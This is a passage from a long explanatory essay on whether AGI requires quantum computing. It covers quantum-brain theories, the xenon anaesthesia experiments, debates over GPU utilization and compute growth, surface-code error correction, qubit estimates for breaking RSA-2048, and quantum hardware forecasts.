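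For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the pattern of electric charge that moves along the tube. He calculated that a superposition of the kink in two positions would last about 10^-13 seconds, counting only the electrical pull of the nearest ion outside the tube. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so both results are too short by more than ten orders of magnitude. He concluded that the brain is a classical system as far as thinking is concerned. He added that even if some other part of the brain could hold a quantum state for longer, the state would be lost as soon as that part communicated with the neurons.

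Hagan and colleagues agree that a neuron cannot usefully be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but they point out that Orch OR never required this. They also object that Tegmark's moving kink isn't part of the theory. In Orch OR, the alternative shapes of tubulin differ by only about the width of an atomic nucleus. This is roughly ten million times smaller than the separation Tegmark assumed, and a smaller separation is harder to detect from its effect on the surroundings. Hagan and colleagues also treated tubulin as a molecule with a positive and a negative end, not as a bare charge, and accounted for how water weakens electrical forces. They estimated that the superposition would last between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds.

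That is around a billion times longer than Tegmark's figure but still much too short for Orch OR. Hagan and colleagues suggest that a gel forms around bundles of microtubules and orders the nearby water, which keeps other ions at a distance. This raises their estimate to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second. The gel would then dissolve to let the microtubules communicate with the rest of the cell, which is also their answer to Tegmark's point about neurons.

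Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński were right that Tegmark had modelled something different from Orch OR. But their longest estimated coherence times depend on shielding that they inferred from the general behaviour of gels and water. They did not measure a quantum state in a microtubule. Even a tenth of a second is less than the half second that a billion tubulins would need to collapse under Orch OR. A larger group would collapse sooner, but it would also have more contact with its surroundings.

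Hagan and colleagues also argued that Tegmark's formula must be wrong because it implies that quantum states become shorter-lived as the temperature approaches absolute zero, the opposite of what physicists observe. The 2004 paper *Quantum Models of Mind* finds a mistake in this argument. Whoever is right, Orch OR's main weakness is that its supporters still need evidence that microtubules hold quantum states for long enough and that the brain computes with them. A calculation showing that such states might survive doesn't provide evidence of either.

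### The xenon experiments

Spiropulu and Neven's biological evidence for a quantum theory of consciousness comes from xenon, an anaesthetic gas. Xenon's isotopes have different nuclei but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The nuclei of xenon-129 and xenon-131 have spin, a quantum property that makes them act like tiny magnets, while those of xenon-132 and xenon-134 have no spin. Spiropulu and Neven report early, unpublished data in which anaesthetic strength varied between isotopes.

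Li and colleagues had already found a difference of this kind in mice in 2018. The mice received xenon with a small dose of another anaesthetic, isoflurane, and the xenon isotopes with spin were less potent. *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems* (2026) puts the difference at about 45%, while *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 30%. Both figures may describe the same result, because a gas is about 31% less potent if mice need 45% more of it for the same effect. Mass is an unlikely explanation, since xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1%.

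If the result holds up, nuclear spin affects how xenon works as an anaesthetic. That would be surprising, but it could be explained without quantum computing. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the spin changes how a pair of electrons recombines during a chemical reaction. Some biologists think a similar process lets birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems* gives an even less exotic explanation, in which xenon atoms with spin pass less easily through the body's tissue, so the dose has less effect.

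Neven and colleagues planned to repeat the test on fruit flies and on brain organoids, which are small clumps of lab-grown brain tissue. According to *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review of the field, the results are still to come. A positive result would not automatically support Penrose and Hameroff, because Neven and his co-authors think that a moment of consciousness arises when a superposition forms, whereas Penrose and Hameroff link consciousness to the superposition's collapse.

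Supporters of the microtubule theory also cite other experiments. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* presents the delay as support for the theory. But neurons also use microtubules to transport materials, so a drug that stabilises them could affect anaesthesia in many ways that don't involve quantum effects. The same paper cites brain scans in which researchers believe they detected entanglement, a quantum connection between particles. They inferred this from a signal that they thought a scanner could not pick up without entanglement, so a classical explanation for the signal would remove the evidence.

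### From a quantum brain to a quantum AGI

Even if neurons turn out to use quantum effects, this would not show that intelligence needs them. Transistors also depend on quantum mechanics, yet the computers made from them are classical. Hagan and colleagues mention that the retina can respond to single photons, but electronic sensors can do this too and then pass the result to a classical computer. To show that AGI needs quantum computing, someone would have to find a calculation that the brain does with quantum states, that is essential to intelligence, and that no classical method could do with a reasonable amount of computing resources. The best-known strengths of quantum computers don't suggest such a calculation. One of them is factoring large numbers, which people do very badly.

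A theory of consciousness also does not by itself explain cognitive ability. Spiropulu and Neven write that if quantum processes give rise to consciousness and free will, "only Quantum AI" could expand human consciousness. They call quantum computing necessary here, but for a goal other than AGI. AGI is defined by the cognitive tasks a system can do, and chess programs beat every human player even though no one has settled whether they have experiences. Consciousness would matter for AGI if some cognitive task were impossible without it. Spiropulu and Neven observe that AI is "entirely stumped" when asked to explain conscious experience, but people have not explained it either.

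Ordinary quantum mechanics can also give the argument only limited support, because a classical computer can simulate any quantum computer. It does this by tracking all the quantum computer's amplitudes through each operation and using random numbers to imitate the final measurement. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, which fit in the memory of a good laptop, and 50 qubits have a million times as many. Beyond that, the simulation can save memory by calculating the contributions to an answer one at a time, though this could take longer than the age of the universe. A quantum computer can therefore be vastly faster than a classical one, but a classical computer with unlimited time and memory could solve every problem that a quantum computer can.

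If the brain were an ordinary quantum computer, a classical AGI would still be possible in principle but might be too slow to be useful, which would be a good practical reason to build quantum computers. Penrose makes the stronger claim that no program could reproduce human understanding, however long it ran. Ordinary quantum computing cannot support this claim, because a classical computer could run the same program slowly, so he adds a new kind of physical collapse that no computer can calculate. If he is right, a million-qubit computer of the kind companies are now trying to build would fail to reach AGI for the same reason as a classical one.

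In *Machine learning & artificial intelligence in the quantum domain*, a long review of the field, Dunjko and Briegel (2017) concluded that "quantum computers may not be necessary for general AI". The human brain is the usual example of an intelligent system, and they saw no uncontroversial reason to think that quantum effects play a critical part in it. They still expected quantum computers to become an integral part of AI, because the best AI systems always rely on the best computers available. Both were physicists who worked on quantum machine learning, so they had no obvious reason to play down its importance.

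The evidence about the brain still supports this cautious judgement, which leaves open whether people can make classical chips good enough to match the brain. Dettmers doubted that they could.

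## The view that classical computers are enough

People who think classical computers are enough for AGI disagree about how close the hardware is to its limits. Some say developers waste most of the computing power they already own, so chips are nowhere near a limit that matters. Others accept that compute cannot keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030, but think AGI could well arrive before growth slows.

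### Dan Fu's reply to Dettmers

Dan Fu answered Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* within a week, in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego and vice president of kernels at Together AI, which rents out computing power and runs AI models for customers. Kernels are small programs that carry out operations on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Fu's job is to get more work out of existing chips, so he knows the subject well, but his employer also gains if people believe him.

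According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises the essay, Fu makes three claims about hardware:

- Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity. Running a model often uses less than 10%.
- Developers have not yet exhausted the gains from lower-precision arithmetic, especially from training with 4-bit numbers.
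- Today's models are a "lagging indicator" of what hardware can do. Developers trained them on older chips, and clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest GPUs had barely begun to have an effect.

Fu concludes that designing software and hardware together will bring another order of magnitude in performance.

### What better utilization is worth

Utilization is the arithmetic that a model needs divided by the most that the chips could do in the time they spend on it. The imaginary 100-billion-parameter model from earlier takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. With 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, training would take a week at full speed, 35 days at 20% utilization, and 17 days at 40%. At 40%, the developer could also train for the full 35 days and do twice as much training, which would require another 10,000 chips at 20%.

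The compute used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, so doubling utilization equals about six months of growth. A developer who has reached 40% utilization can, with much more difficulty, double it again to 80%, but after that only a quarter more is possible. Better utilization makes every later training run cheaper, but it doesn't make compute grow any faster from year to year.

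Some developers may have made this gain already. In *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%*, a short blog post about a news report, ypyl (2026) puts typical utilization at other AI companies at 40%. This may be higher than Fu's 20% partly because the two figures use different peak speeds. A recent chip can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a run at 40% of the 16-bit peak is at about 20% of the 8-bit peak. If developers typically reach 40% of the relevant peak, they can gain at most another factor of 2.5.

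The figure for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is much lower. The Information reported utilization of around 11% on about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. At 40% utilization, xAI could do the same work with fewer than 140,000 GPUs. The blog post attributes the low figure to gaps between training runs and delays in synchronizing tens of thousands of GPUs, and adds that some teams reportedly reran finished tests to raise their utilization figures. Fu can cite the low utilization as evidence of a large reserve of unused computing power, but it also fits Dettmers's 2020 argument that communication between chips makes large clusters hard to use.

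Low utilization doesn't prove that engineers can't raise it. In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask describes a company that can train a model in three months for $100 million or eight months for $10 million. A company in a race will pay the $100 million rather than spend five more months saving money, because being first attracts customers, investors and staff.

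Memory is a more serious obstacle. If Dettmers is right that memory cannot keep up with the arithmetic circuits, much of the idle 80% isn't available. Software can sometimes reduce this problem. Fu worked on FlashAttention, which made existing chips faster at the step where a transformer calculates how strongly each token relates to the others. For 10,000 tokens, this step involves a table of 100 million numbers. The older method wrote the table to the GPU's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention gets the same result by working through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. But engineers have to find such a method for each operation, and some data will always have to move.

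The memory problem is worse when running a model. In the earlier example, generating one token at a time for one user reached only about 0.5% of an A100's peak speed. Serving 20 users each time the GPU reads the parameters would raise this to about 10%, so Fu's single-digit figure is plausible for a service with few simultaneous users. The Information reports that low utilization is less of a problem with finished models, because developers can run them more predictably. Both accounts may be right, since a GPU can be in use all day and spend most of that time waiting for memory.

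In his 2025 essay, Dettmers calls running models efficiently at large scale "largely a solved engineering problem", which is hard to reconcile with Fu's figure. But he too sees room for software to improve, at least for smaller operators. He writes that better software would let people run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run theirs, without their enormous number of users.

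### Smaller numbers and bigger clusters

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles the operations a suitably designed chip can do each second. It also halves the data that has to move, which helps with the memory problem. Low precision causes the most difficulty in training, which consists of many tiny adjustments to the parameters. If the available values are 0.5 apart, an adjustment of 0.01 disappears in rounding, so developers have to keep a more precise copy of the parameters or find another way to preserve small changes.

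Developers have begun to use up this gain. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis tested in 2026, has 4-bit parameters in its experts and 8-bit parameters in the part that relates tokens to one another. Fu's argument for more headroom doesn't depend on going below 4 bits.

Doubling utilization and getting another doubling from 4-bit training would give developers four times as much useful compute, or about a year's growth at recent rates. Raising utilization from 20% to 100%, which nobody expects, and adding the doubling from 4-bit training would give the tenfold gain that Fu hopes for, or about twenty months' growth. Gains of this size could make AGI cheaper and perhaps bring it forward, but they are too small to settle whether classical computers can reach it.

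Fu's point about clusters could matter more. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs is about fifty times the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3, which had about 2,000. Nobody can judge what the larger clusters will do from models trained on smaller ones. But this is a different kind of headroom, because somebody has to buy the chips. A 100,000-GPU cluster is as much an example of the rising costs that Dettmers complains of as a reason to expect better models.

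### What Dettmers and Fu agree on

The two debated their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* They agreed that it was important to make AI useful and spread it through the economy, and that coding agents were already valuable. Fu said agents had crossed a threshold even in writing GPU kernels, a task he considered exceptionally hard. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. Both thought the results depend heavily on the person directing the agents. Fu compared using agents to managing interns, who need clear context, tasks broken into manageable pieces and someone who can judge their work.

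Given this agreement, their views are less opposed than their essay titles suggest. Dettmers's definition of AGI includes physical work, while Together AI describes the dispute as one over the road to "generally useful AI". Fu could be right that machines will become much more useful even if Dettmers is right that they will not do everything humans do. Fu gives evidence that people already get good work out of AI when a human guides it, but this doesn't show that a system can match humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

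The kernels do matter to the hardware dispute because if AI can write better ones, it can raise the utilization of the chips it runs on, which leaves more compute for developing the next model. Dettmers expects this loop to fade quickly because each improvement leaves less room for further gains. He is right about utilization, which cannot exceed 100%, but the same loop could also produce better algorithms, and nobody knows how far those can improve.

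They also discussed alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs, including AMD's chips, Google's TPUs and the wafer-scale processors made by Cerebras. All of these are classical.

### Copying a brain and matching one

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist and studies the brain's algorithms, disputes an older part of Dettmers's case. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, subtitled "Why the Singularity Is Nowhere Near", Dettmers (2015) estimated the brain's computing power from the detailed processing inside its neurons. Byrnes replies that matching the brain's abilities is a different task from copying its hardware in detail.

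Suppose a pocket calculator has 5,000 transistors and takes 1,000 cycles to multiply two numbers. A computer would need at least five million operations to imitate every transistor in every cycle, but only one to multiply the numbers directly. An estimate based on the imitation would therefore overstate the computation needed for multiplication by a factor of millions.

Besides computing, a neuron has to grow, repair itself, produce energy and make its own proteins, none of which a chip has to do. Even the chemistry that carries information may be a roundabout way of doing something simple, because evolution had to build it out of cells. An AI system also doesn't have to use the brain's algorithm if another one gives equally good results.

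The comparison's weakness is that people know what a calculator computes but not what the brain computes, so they can't tell which of the brain's details are unnecessary. For instance, some of the chemistry inside neurons might be essential to learning quickly from a few examples, and any machine with the same ability might then need a comparable amount of computation. Byrnes's distinction therefore shows that a detailed count of the brain's activity is not a minimum for AGI, but it doesn't prove that AGI needs little compute. His own, much lower estimate is in "How much computation human-level AI needs".

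The argument weakens Dettmers's 2020 position, which assumed that AGI needs something like the brain's full processing, more than it weakens his 2025 position. Progress could become too expensive to continue even if AGI needs much less computation than a brain does.

### AGI by about 2030, or a slowdown

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, set out the more moderate view in early 2025. He argued that AI would keep improving quickly until at least 2028, and that progress would then probably slow unless AI had become good enough to speed up its own development. He uses "AGI" to mean roughly a system that matches humans at most knowledge work, which is close to the definition used here.

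Todd's argument starts with two growth rates. Each year, developers were using about four times as much compute to train leading models, and better algorithms were making each unit of compute go about three times as far. Together, these increase "effective compute" twelvefold a year, or about 300,000-fold in five years. Todd says an increase of that size separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs in 2019, from GPT-4, which beat most school-leavers in university entrance exams. He expected developers to be able to train a model with about 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by around 2028.

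Todd also pointed to ways of improving models besides making them larger. Developers can give a model problems with checkable answers and reinforce the chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers. They can also let it work on a problem for longer, and give it tools and a memory so that it can carry out a whole project. Small gains in reliability have large effects on long tasks. Raising a system's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a twenty-step task from about 12% to about 82%.

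Todd expected the slowdown because money, chips, electricity and trained researchers would all become harder to add at around the same time, between 2028 and 2032 (see "How far classical computing can still grow" for the figures). If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by only 50% a year, another 300,000-fold increase would take more than fifteen years instead of five. He thought the slowdown would be gradual and AGI could still come later, but with a lower chance in any given year.

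A shortage of resources after 2030 lowers the chance of AGI in the 2030s, but it doesn't raise the chance before then. Todd bases his case for AGI before 2030 on a separate argument about the trends in what AI can do. He put the odds of the fast and slow outcomes at roughly 50:50, though he said his figure for the fast one varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He thought it overconfident to give AGI less than a 10% chance before 2030.

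The objection he took most seriously is that AI may become excellent at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, vague ones. Developers can reinforce correct answers to a maths problem, but it takes years to find out whether a business strategy or a research programme was any good. If half of a programmer's job is writing code and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole job becomes less than twice as fast. AI might then bring in too little money to pay for the next, much larger training run.

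Todd replied that AI was managing longer and longer tasks. He extrapolated from measurements by METR, which tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. He expected AI to handle six-hour tasks by the end of 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 16 hours or more as the task length at which one model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded half the time by May of that year. On this measure, Todd's forecast was too cautious. But METR's tasks have clear goals and checkable results, so even a very good score leaves much of the objection unanswered.

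Todd and Dettmers disagree less about hardware than their conclusions suggest. Both think steady progress requires exponentially growing resources, and Todd expects developers to sustain that growth for only a few years longer than Dettmers does. Those extra years matter a great deal if AI is already close to being able to do AI research, but much less if it lacks something that more compute won't provide.

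### Where the views part

The largest disagreement is over how much compute AGI needs. Estimates of the brain's computing speed span sixteen orders of magnitude, while Fu and Dettmers differ by about one order of magnitude over how much hardware capacity is wasted. Their dispute can decide whether AGI is possible only if AGI needs slightly more compute than current hardware can deliver, because existing chips are already enough if it needs much less, and even perfect utilization won't help if it needs a million times more.

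Better algorithms could make up a much larger shortfall. At Todd's rate of threefold a year, they would reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that brain-scale computing in 2023 cost five orders of magnitude more than a human worker. Ten years of such gains would close most of that gap, even if chips never improved again. Dettmers doubts that the gains can continue.

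His own research shows how large they can be on a narrow task. He and his intern Ethan Shen trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of finding a function in a codebase from a description. By his account, it then searched code almost as well as the leading models, which are far larger. But the leading models could already do this. Todd's threefold rate likewise measures how cheaply developers can repeat a known result, and it may be a poor guide to the cost of an ability that no AI system has yet.

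Quantum computers matter to this argument only for people who think that chips and algorithms together will fall short of AGI, as Chapman did and as Dettmers did in 2020. Fu's and Todd's arguments don't rely on quantum computers, so evidence that quantum computers are disappointing or decades away would not weaken either argument.

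## What a million-qubit computer could do and when one might exist

### Where the figure comes from

Nobody appears to have published a calculation showing that AGI needs a million qubits. People who call quantum computing necessary tend to base their case on how much computing AGI would take. *Why True Artificial General Intelligence Requires Quantum Computing*, a post on a hobby blog, cites the massive computing demands of training an AGI. But nobody can calculate how many qubits those demands would require without a quantum algorithm for AGI.

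The million-qubit figure in the AGI debate probably comes from code-breaking research and company plans. Researchers have estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take about a million physical qubits. PsiQuantum and Google have also used the number as a target, for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Jeremy O'Brien, who was building a million-qubit machine as head of PsiQuantum, said that "you need a million qubit quantum computer to do anything useful" (De Novellis, 2023, *PsiQuantum CEO*). Google planned to build an error-corrected machine of that size by the end of the decade, according to *The power of quantum computers grows at a double exponential rate*, a social media post about a talk by Hartmut Neven.

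### How error correction uses up qubits

Breaking the encryption takes billions of operations, so at today's physical error rates a million-qubit machine would use most of its qubits to correct errors.

A classical computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for a qubit, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied and measuring it destroys the superposition. The surface code, which most of these estimates use, instead encodes one logical qubit in a square grid of physical qubits. About half of them, the data qubits, jointly hold the logical qubit's state. The others, the measure qubits, repeatedly check small groups of neighbouring data qubits for changes. The checks show where something went wrong without revealing the state, and a classical computer uses them to work out which errors most likely occurred.

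The grid's width in data qubits is its code distance, d. A grid of distance d has d² data qubits and d² − 1 measure qubits, or 2d² − 1 in total. Distance 3 therefore takes 17 physical qubits, distance 5 takes 49 and distance 7 takes 97. A larger grid is safer because more errors have to occur together before the classical computer draws the wrong conclusion. At distance 3 two errors can be enough, but at distance 7 it takes four. This gives an approximate rule:

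logical error rate ∝ (p / p_threshold)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, and the threshold is around 1% for the surface code. If p is above the threshold, a larger grid raises the logical error rate because the extra qubits add errors faster than the code can correct them. If p is below the threshold, increasing the distance by two divides the logical error rate by about p_threshold / p, which is a factor of ten when p is a tenth of the threshold.

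Google showed in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) that a larger grid of physical qubits can lower the logical error rate. On Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits, increasing the grid's distance from 3 to 5 and then to 7 divided the logical error rate by 2.14 at each step. At distance 7, the logical qubit had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle of checks, and each cycle took about a microsecond. It kept its state for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. The distance-7 grid used 101 qubits, including four added to remove a particular kind of error.

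Willow was the first clear evidence that adding physical qubits makes a surface-code logical qubit better. But its logical qubit lasted less than a thousandth of a second, which is far too short for a calculation that takes hours. Breaking the encryption would require an error rate of about 10^-15 per cycle. If each step up in code distance kept dividing errors by 2.14, a logical qubit that reliable would need distance 81 and about 13,000 physical qubits. By the same rule, halving the physical error rate would reduce this to about 3,700, so modest improvements in hardware could make the machine much smaller.

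The rule also assumes that errors are mostly independent, but some are not. On a similar 72-qubit chip, Google's team found bursts of errors that hit about 30 neighbouring qubits at once. These happened about once an hour, and the team did not know why. In a simpler code used to look for rare failures, the bursts kept the error rate above about 10^-10 per cycle, which is 100,000 times too high for breaking the encryption.

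### What it takes to break RSA

RSA-2048 is a form of encryption that an attacker can break by factoring a 2,048-bit number. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that this would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the estimate to under a million. Both papers assume a grid of superconducting qubits that interact only with their neighbours, have an error rate of 0.1%, and go through a million rounds of error checks a second.

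The 2025 method needs about 1,400 logical qubits. Most of them are idle at any given moment, and Gidney stores those more densely than the ones in use:

| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense storage for idle qubits | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Ordinary storage for active qubits | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Computing area | | | 170,352 |
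| **Whole machine** | | | **897,864** |

The dense storage uses smaller grids, which are too unreliable on their own, so Gidney adds checks that cover whole rows and columns of grids. These work much like row and column totals in a spreadsheet, where a single wrong entry makes one row total and one column total wrong, and together these show where it is. Active qubits have to stay in full-sized grids, where the machine can operate on them quickly. If idle qubits needed full-sized grids too, the machine would have about 2.1 million physical qubits.

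The calculation consists mostly of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1, and a computer can do any ordinary arithmetic by combining such gates. Performing them in the surface code takes a lot of resources, because each one uses up a specially prepared quantum state, called a magic state, which the machine has to make in a separate area called a factory. Gidney's design has six factories, which together produce a magic state every 25 microseconds.

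Factoring the number takes about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over nine or ten runs of twelve hours each. Gidney calculates a total time of 4.96 days, which he rounds up to a week. He also rounds the physical qubit count up to a million.

A machine with a million logical qubits, each in a full-sized grid, would need about 1.4 billion physical qubits even before adding any factories.

### Fewer qubits for the same job

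In 2025, Gidney saw no way to reduce the total number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware, and in 2026 several groups made different assumptions.

*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates that factoring would take fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. It replaces the surface code with QLDPC codes, in which many logical qubits share one large block of physical ones, but the error checks have to connect qubits that are far apart. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), each qubit would need connections to ten others and the calculation would take nearly a month. That paper describes a simpler machine, with half a million qubits, for breaking another common form of encryption, based on elliptic curves. It considers this machine better understood and probably easier to build than the QLDPC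 one.

Distant qubits are easier to connect if they are neutral atoms, which lasers can hold in place and move around. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, designed a block of 5,278 atoms that would store 1,480 logical qubits, using fewer than four atoms for each. They estimate that about 102,000 atoms could factor the number in 97 days, and that 11,000 to 14,000 could do it much more slowly. They assume a cycle of checks takes a millisecond, which is a thousand times longer than on Gidney's machine but still faster than in recent experiments. Most of the team work at Oratomic, a company that would benefit from a favourable estimate.

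*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest recent estimate of the number of qubits needed for a calculation of only a few days. Most of the team works at the quantum computing company Alice & Bob. Ordinary qubits are prone to both bit-flip errors, which turn 0 into 1 or the reverse, and phase-flip errors, which change the sign of an amplitude. Bit flips are extremely rare in cat qubits, so the machine can use most of its spare qubits to correct phase flips. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about a hundred years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If it went only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

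| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Kind of qubit | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | Superconducting | 900,000 | 5 days |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Superconducting | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Cain and colleagues | Neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3 days |

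The low estimates are much more speculative than Gidney's because they depend on hardware that nobody has demonstrated at this scale. Still, by changing the error-correcting codes and the hardware, researchers reduced the estimate of a million qubits by a factor of between ten and forty in about a year and a half. If AGI did need a quantum computer, the number of physical qubits would depend on the same choices, so we can infer little about AGI from the million-qubit figure.

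### How fast it would be

Gidney's machine would do 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in about five days, or about 15,000 a second. A single AI chip does around 10^15 FLOP/s. Even if one Toffoli gate could do the work of one FLOP, which is a very generous assumption, matching that chip would take more than 60 billion of these quantum computers.

Training a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take one of these quantum computers about 10^15 years, more than 70,000 times the age of the universe. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips at full speed would finish in two months. That training run uses about 80 times as much compute as training the imaginary 100-billion-parameter model from earlier. Even running that smaller model after training would be far too slow, because it needs 200 billion FLOP to write one token, which would take the quantum computer five months.

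In reality, one Toffoli gate does much less than one FLOP. Adding two n-bit whole numbers takes n − 1 Toffoli gates, and multiplying two 16-bit decimal numbers takes roughly a hundred. Gidney allows two milliseconds for each of his largest additions, which use 33-bit numbers, so his machine would do only about 500 of them a second. It would also have too little memory for the model's 100 billion parameters. If it stored numbers as ordinary bits, its 1,400 logical qubits would hold fewer than ninety 16-bit numbers.

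The designs from 2026 would still be far too slow for the training run. The cat-qubit machine would do about 27,000 Toffoli gates a second. Pappalardo and colleagues also describe a version with about 611,000 cat qubits that would factor the number in an hour and a quarter. If that version needed the same number of gates, it would do about 1.6 million a second, and the training run would take about ten trillion years.

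A million-qubit computer therefore can't make up for a shortage of ordinary computing power, which Chapman wanted one to do and Dettmers thought one might do. It could help only by running an algorithm that needs vastly fewer steps. For Gidney's machine to finish the training run in a year, the algorithm would have to take fewer than 5 × 10^11 operations instead of 5 × 10^26. The section "Whether quantum algorithms would speed up machine learning" discusses how likely such algorithms are.

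Other uses are more promising. Quantum computers should be good at simulating molecules, whose behaviour is quantum mechanical, and algorithms for this already exist. Aaronson's *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* (July 2026) suggested that such simulations might help chemists run the Haber-Bosch process, which makes most of the world's fertiliser, with less energy. A reader, Vladimir, questioned how much quantum computers would help chemistry. He argued that chemists mostly want to find a molecule's lowest-energy state, and that no known quantum method does this efficiently unless they can already prepare something close to the answer. Aaronson replied that chemists he trusts also care about how fast reactions go, and expect that they can often make a good enough starting guess.

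### Machines in late 2026

The most impressive results so far come from machines with about a hundred physical qubits. In October 2026, Quantinuum announced that a logical qubit on Helios, its 98-qubit machine, had an error rate of 0.0005% per cycle of checks. According to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*, Helios stores its qubits in charged barium atoms and moves them so that any two can interact directly. Each step up in code distance divided the error rate by about 12, compared with 2.14 on Willow. The logical qubit used a different code from Willow's and took 37 physical qubits at distance 7.

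This measures how well Helios stores information, and computing with that information is harder. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) cites a New Scientist report that a simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000. Factoring would need failure rates well below one in a billion. Quantinuum projects that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. It expects Apollo, its first fully error-corrected computer, by 2029.

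IBM (2026) reported a calculation with 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates, which are hard to perform with error correction, as are Toffoli gates. A single run of Gidney's factoring method needs 20 times as many logical qubits and about 700 million Toffoli gates, so the number of reliable operations has much further to grow than the number of logical qubits. The US Department of Energy has set a target of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 of these operations by late 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026). Even if someone meets that target, each factoring run will still need about 7,000 times as many operations.

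IBM's 2025 roadmap scheduled a machine called Starling for 2029, which would run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, and a successor called Blue Jay for 2033, which would run a billion operations on 2,000 logical qubits. Blue Jay would be roughly large enough for Gidney's method. IBM is also using denser error-correcting codes, so Blue Jay might need far fewer than a million physical qubits.

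Neutral atoms are furthest ahead in number of qubits. Cain and colleagues note that researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, though without computing with them, and have run error-corrected operations on up to 500. Mohseni and Scherer (2024), in *How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer*, list unsolved problems in hardware, manufacturing, software and algorithms that make it hard to scale up any of these machines. They propose using the chip industry's existing methods to make better qubits, and linking quantum processors to each other and to classical computers. *The Pinnacle Architecture* notes that on many kinds of hardware, a million-qubit machine would have to be split across networked devices, which is one reason to aim for 100,000 qubits instead.

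### Forecasts and Neven's law

The most systematic forecast, Sevilla and Riedel's *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), is now six years old. Sevilla and Riedel extended the trends in record qubit counts and error rates for superconducting machines, then combined them to estimate how many logical qubits a machine could support. Their model gives a 90% probability that a computer able to break RSA-2048 will arrive between mid-2039 and mid-2058, with a median of early 2050.

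Sevilla and Riedel considered this forecast optimistic because they had assumed that exponential progress would continue and had ignored signs that designers have to trade the number of qubits against their quality. But they also set much stricter requirements than researchers would today. They required 4,100 logical qubits, three times as many as Gidney needs, and required each to be more reliable. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, their formula gives about 16 million physical qubits, 18 times Gidney's total. A lower requirement would bring the date forward by years. Starting the trend in 2014 instead of 2007 also gave substantially earlier dates, but they had too little data to tell whether progress had really sped up.

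The experts in a survey they cite were more optimistic. Half thought a quantum computer was likely or highly likely to be able to break RSA-2048 by 2035, and 23% thought the same for 2030. Meeting the 2030 date now looks very hard, given that the best machines have about a hundred qubits. Aaronson, who is confident that the theory is right, says he doesn't know how many years it will take to build a large machine.

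Neven's law is far more optimistic than any of this. It holds that the power of quantum computers grows doubly exponentially, as in the sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536, where each number is the square of the one before. The reasoning is that the number of usable qubits doubles at regular intervals and each extra qubit doubles the work a classical computer needs to simulate the machine.

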